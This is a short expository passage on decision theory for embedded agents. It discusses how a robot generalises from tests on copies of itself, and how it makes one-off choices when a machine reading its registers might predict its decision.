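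A designer can test risky actions in simulation or on cheap copies of a robot, much as natural selection has filtered countless organisms. The robot then has to decide whether what happened to a copy would also happen to it. It can learn something about stairs from a copy's fall off a test bench, but how much depends on which differences between the bench and the stairs matter. To judge which differences matter, the robot needs a model of what its own action would change.

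One-time choices raise the same difficulty even when they are safe. A robot that must accept or refuse a single offer can't try both answers, so it has to rely on similar earlier choices. Suppose it has taken a five-dollar bill from a table many times and now must choose between two bills while a machine reads its registers. Its experience covers the bills but not the machine, and whether the earlier trials still apply depends on whether the machine's reading would change with the robot's choice.
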